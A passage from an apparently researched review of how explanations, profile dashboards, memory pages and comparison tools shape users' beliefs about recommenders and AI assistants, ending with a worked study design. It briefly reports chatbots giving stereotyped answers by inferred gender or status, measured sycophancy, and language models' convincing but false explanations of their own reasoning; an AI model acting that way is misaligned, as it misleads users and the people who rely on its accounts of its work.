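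A warning such as "This assistant may forget things" might make a user less confident, but even a good warning doesn't show her whether the assistant has forgotten her nut allergy.

### Explanations

Shops often explain a recommendation with a line such as "based on your purchases". Weidig and Kuehnl, in *Improving the effectiveness of personalized recommendations through attributional cues*, asked 296 people to imagine buying a tablet from a retailer they had used before. Everyone saw the same three recommended tablets, either with no explanation, with a line saying the recommendations were based on their own purchases and account, or with a line saying they were based on the purchases of similar customers. The line about their own data raised agreement that the recommendations reflected something about them from 2.91 to 4.16 on a seven-point scale. People who agreed more also trusted the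 recommendations more, though the trust may have led to the agreement.

In a second experiment, participants imagined wanting an all-inclusive holiday in Greece, but half of them got recommendations for Dublin and Iceland. The line about their own data raised agreement by 1.49 points in this group and by only 0.67 in the group offered Greece. Weidig and Kuehnl see the line as a cheap way to make poor recommendations more effective. It fails as a way of correcting beliefs, because an offer of Iceland is evidence that the travel agency has misread the customer, and the line made people more likely to see themselves in the offer anyway.

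The line also contains no information about the particular recommendation, since it would read the same above Iceland as above Greece. Even empty explanations can persuade people. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites research in which animations that only simulated transparency made people overconfident in a system that was making mistakes. A designer can test an explanation by moving it to a different recommendation. If it still seems to fit, it can't help anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

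Springer and Whittaker tested an explanation that did contain information. They used a working version of the E-meter, the gauge that had moved at random in their earlier pilot. This version rated the emotion in a text from 0 to 100 by adding up weights for 600 words, and was off by about 16 points on average. Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience. Some saw only the gauge, while others also saw words turn green, orange or red according to their weights.

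The colours taught people how the meter worked. Those who saw them generally understood that it scored one word at a time, while some who saw only the gauge thought it responded to how fast they typed. But the colours' effect on how accurate people thought the meter was depended on whether the gauge matched the writer's own view of the text. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the colours lowered the accuracy rating by 1.4 points when the two agreed and raised it by 1.8 when they were three points apart. People whose text had been scored wrongly could see that the meter at least scored most words sensibly, while those whose text had been scored correctly noticed errors, such as "I was not thrilled" counting as positive because of "thrilled".

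Without the colours, people's accuracy ratings closely followed how well the meter had read their one text (r = −0.90 with the size of the mismatch). With the colours, the link was weak (r = −0.18), so people were worse at judging whether that reading was right. But the colours may have given them more accurate beliefs about how the meter would read other texts. A single correct reading is weak evidence about the next one, and someone who has seen the mistake with "not thrilled" knows something useful about the meter. Asking people to predict its reading of a new sentence would have shown whether the colours helped in this way.

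Hiding the details can create false beliefs too. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 74 people use both versions of the meter. People expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate, but after using both, half preferred it and half preferred the plain gauge. About a quarter of those who chose the gauge said it took the context of their writing into account, which neither version did.

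Springer and Whittaker propose starting with simple feedback and giving details when users ask for them. This would suit people who found the colours distracting, but someone who is happy with a false theory has no reason to ask. Correct details can also confuse people. The meter treated "I" as slightly negative, in line with research linking first-person pronouns to low mood, and several participants took this for a mistake. Springer and Whittaker based their proposal on this experiment and 12 interviews, and did not compare it with showing everything at once.

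### Showing users the profile

A more direct approach is to show people what the system assumes about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with Llama 2, an early open model from Meta. As a language model reads a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these lists:

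probability = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the model's list of numbers, θ is a list of weights learned from invented conversations, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Adding a multiple of a similar list of weights to x makes the model answer as if the user were, say, a man. The dashboard displayed the readings during the conversation, and users could change a reading and regenerate the answer.

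Nineteen people tried the dashboard, and after six turns of conversation its readings matched their actual age, gender and education 78% of the time. However, a display meant to correct users' beliefs about a system has to match the system first and the user second. For example, the dashboard wrongly classed one man as female, but this explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

Changing the dashboard's readings exposed stereotypes. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad. Her trust fell, which was appropriate if the gender setting caused the difference. Answers can also differ by chance, so a dashboard like this should let people regenerate an answer with the same settings to see how much it varies. Chen and colleagues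 did not ask participants to predict the readings or their effects, so the study can't show how much people learned. But eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them, or that the model was so accurate, which suggests they learned something.

A later experiment shows that people can like a display without learning much from it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. One group then saw a chart of these traits, calculated from the model's internal activity, while the other saw only definitions.

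Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the chart's scores indicated. Those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and very much wanted to use it again. Yet compared with the other participants, they did not revise their instructions more often, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more at the end (5.60 compared with 5.13, p = 0.042), but the change in trust over the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups, so even this effect is doubtful.

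Participants predicted the traits only before seeing the chart, so it is unknown whether the chart improved their predictions. The scores used to judge those predictions are also uncertain, because they came from the written instructions rather than the chatbot's later replies, and in the researchers' checks they tracked some traits much better than others.

Monteiro and colleagues built a display that links each inference about a ChatGPT user to the messages behind it. Participants were mostly comfortable with what they saw, averaging 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. If a company judged a profile page by how users feel about it and removed the entries that upset them, it would remove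 many of the surprising ones, which users can learn the most from.

Displaying a profile can also mislead users about which system produced it. One participant read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows," although the inference came from the researchers' program, not from ChatGPT.

Pages that list the interests Google and Facebook infer for advertising raise similar problems. Monteiro and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the pages surprised users and helped some of them question or change their profiles. But users can't tell from a listed interest which advertisements it affects. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, so agreeing with the list doesn't show that they have learned anything. An evaluator could mix interests from a user's page with some from a stranger's and ask the user which ones the platform had inferred about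 them.

### Memory pages and notices

A page of saved memories could quickly correct some mistaken beliefs. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought an assistant remembers only within one conversation, and a list of notes from last month would show them that it remembers across conversations. The list would also show that the assistant saves things without being asked, as it did for nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues examined.

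The page can mislead users in other ways. ChatGPT's memory summary may not include every memory, so a user who doesn't find her allergy there could be too sure that it isn't stored. If she does find it, she may assume that the assistant will act on it, but assistants often fail to do so. If she deletes a note, she may think the information is gone even though the old conversation still contains it.

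Users also have to open the page, whereas a notice can reach them when the belief matters. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier sessions that the model could not access. One asked whether it remembered their last conversation. The model said it could not remember it, and the user moved on to a new task. Another asked it to redo "the previous programming problem", and the model asked for details without mentioning that it had no memory of the problem. The user supplied them and the work continued, but the reply did not correct the user's belief.

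The notice should come from the software's own records. Chen and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of how they reached an answer are often convincing but false, so asking the assistant which memories it used is unreliable. Even an accurate record can't show whether those memories changed the answer.

### Comparison and prediction

Letting users switch between a personalized and a generic answer can show them whether the notes made a difference. The switch should produce at least two generic answers, because with only one, users might think every difference in wording came from memory.

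For feeds, the best example is FeedVis, which showed Facebook users the posts missing from their feeds. It worked because users could check a specific belief, such as that a friend had stopped posting, against those posts.

One proposal is to show users a stranger's feed beside their own. This could easily backfire, because users would attribute every difference to personalization, including differences that occur even between identical accounts. Adding a third feed from an account with the same history as the user's would prevent this. Showing several strangers' feeds would also be better than showing one, since a single stranger might happen to share the user's tastes.

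Asking users to predict a result before they see it should make their errors harder to explain away. Experience alone corrects some beliefs. In Kloft and colleagues' experiment, participants' average rating of the AI's effect on their speed fell from 62 before the task to 55 after it, where 50 meant no difference. Their belief that the AI helped them get more letters right did not clearly shrink, perhaps because people can sense their speed more easily than they can count their mistakes. Showing participants their scores might have corrected this belief too.

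But users can't learn a rule from feedback if it never occurs to them. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, almost nobody worked out that one algorithm was counting pronouns, even after practice with feedback. When the rule is this unfamiliar, users also need an explanation.

### Making the effects of a control visible

Another way to make a belief accurate is to change the system to match it. Many people who tell a feed what they want assume that it will respond. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that makes YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, respond more reliably.

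A user writes a preference, such as for more scientific fun facts, and Compass expands it into a list of topics that the user can read and edit. When Compass cannot determine whether a video fits, it prompts the user. If too few matching videos appear, it searches for some and likes them in a background tab to influence YouTube's recommendations, or inserts one into the feed. It notifies the user when it does this. In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version with a settings page but no prompts or automatic adjustments.

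| | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they asked for | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Perceived control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The stronger feeling of control had some basis, unlike the satisfaction that a placebo slider can give, because the feed did contain more of what people had asked for. Users can also forget or misunderstand information that they have to go and find, such as the settings page. One participant forgot that the system existed, and most struggled to understand how it interpreted their preferences.

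The trial was small, and Barua and colleagues did not measure whether people with Compass understood it better. They could have shown participants 20 new videos, asked which ones the system would count as matching a preference, and checked the answers against the system's own scores. Their technical tests suggest that making a system readable can make its matching less accurate. Without example videos, matching worked better with just the name of a preference (AUC 0.90) than with the longer list of topics (0.84). Barua and colleagues kept the list because users can inspect and change it.

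Other designs are still proposals. Wang and colleagues suggest a browser plug-in that warns people about what a language model could infer from their messages, though they would prefer assistants to have this built in. Users may assume that a message without a warning is safe, so a test should check whether using the plug-in leaves people better at spotting possible inferences once it is switched off.

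In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) listened to 24 people explain how they judged posts, then proposed three designs for feeds that users can teach. The designs are based on a method in which a user chooses examples, explains what matters about them, then reviews the algorithm's predictions for new posts and corrects the errors. Reviewing the predictions might teach the user as much as it teaches the algorithm, but the researchers did not test the designs.

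### A worked choice for an assistant with memory

Suppose a company finds that users think its assistant has stored 60% of the facts they mention, when it has stored 40%. Users also wrongly assume that it uses everything it has stored. The company could try one change for each error.

One change is a short weekly quiz. The assistant picks five facts from the user's past conversations, asks the user how likely it is that the assistant stored each one, then shows the answers. It must not save anything from the quiz, because otherwise asking about a fact would store it. Another change is a "compare" button under answers that used memory, which shows two answers to the same request generated without memory. A warning would take less effort than the quiz but wouldn't help users learn which facts are missing from the assistant's memory, and users could overlook a memory page as often as participants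 overlooked the settings in the Compass trial.

The company randomly assigns 224 people to the quiz, the button, both or neither for four weeks. People without the quiz instead answer five general questions about AI, so that both groups spend the same time. For each change, 112 people get it and 112 don't. If individual Brier scores, which measure the error in people's stated probabilities, have a standard deviation of 0.08, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03.

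Before and after, each person is shown 20 randomly chosen facts they have mentioned, none of which appear in the quiz, and estimates the chance that the assistant has stored each one. They also estimate the chance that memory will change the main recommendation in each of ten answers. The researchers check the estimates about stored facts against the log, and the estimates about recommendations by running each request several times with and without memory. They also record trust and satisfaction, but don't count either towards success.

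The table shows three invented results for the quiz.

| After four weeks | Overestimate | AUC | Brier score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quiz | 18 points | 0.65 | 0.26 | Comparison group |
| Quiz, result A | 2 points | 0.75 | 0.20 | Success |
| Quiz, result B | 2 points | 0.65 | 0.23 | Partial success |
| Quiz, result C | 18 points | 0.65 | 0.26 | Failure, even if trust rises |

In result B, people have learned that the assistant stores less than they thought, but not which facts it stores. The company could redesign the quiz to show patterns, for example that the assistant usually saves users' diets and rarely saves facts about their relatives.

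The button succeeds if people become better at predicting when memory will change an answer, and fails if remembering a few striking comparisons leads them to think memory changes every answer. The analysis has to include everyone who had the button, because those who press it are probably already more curious about the system. If hardly anyone presses it and the group's predictions don't improve, the button has failed as a product, but comparing answers might still improve predictions. The company could then open the comparison automatically for one answer a week and repeat the test.
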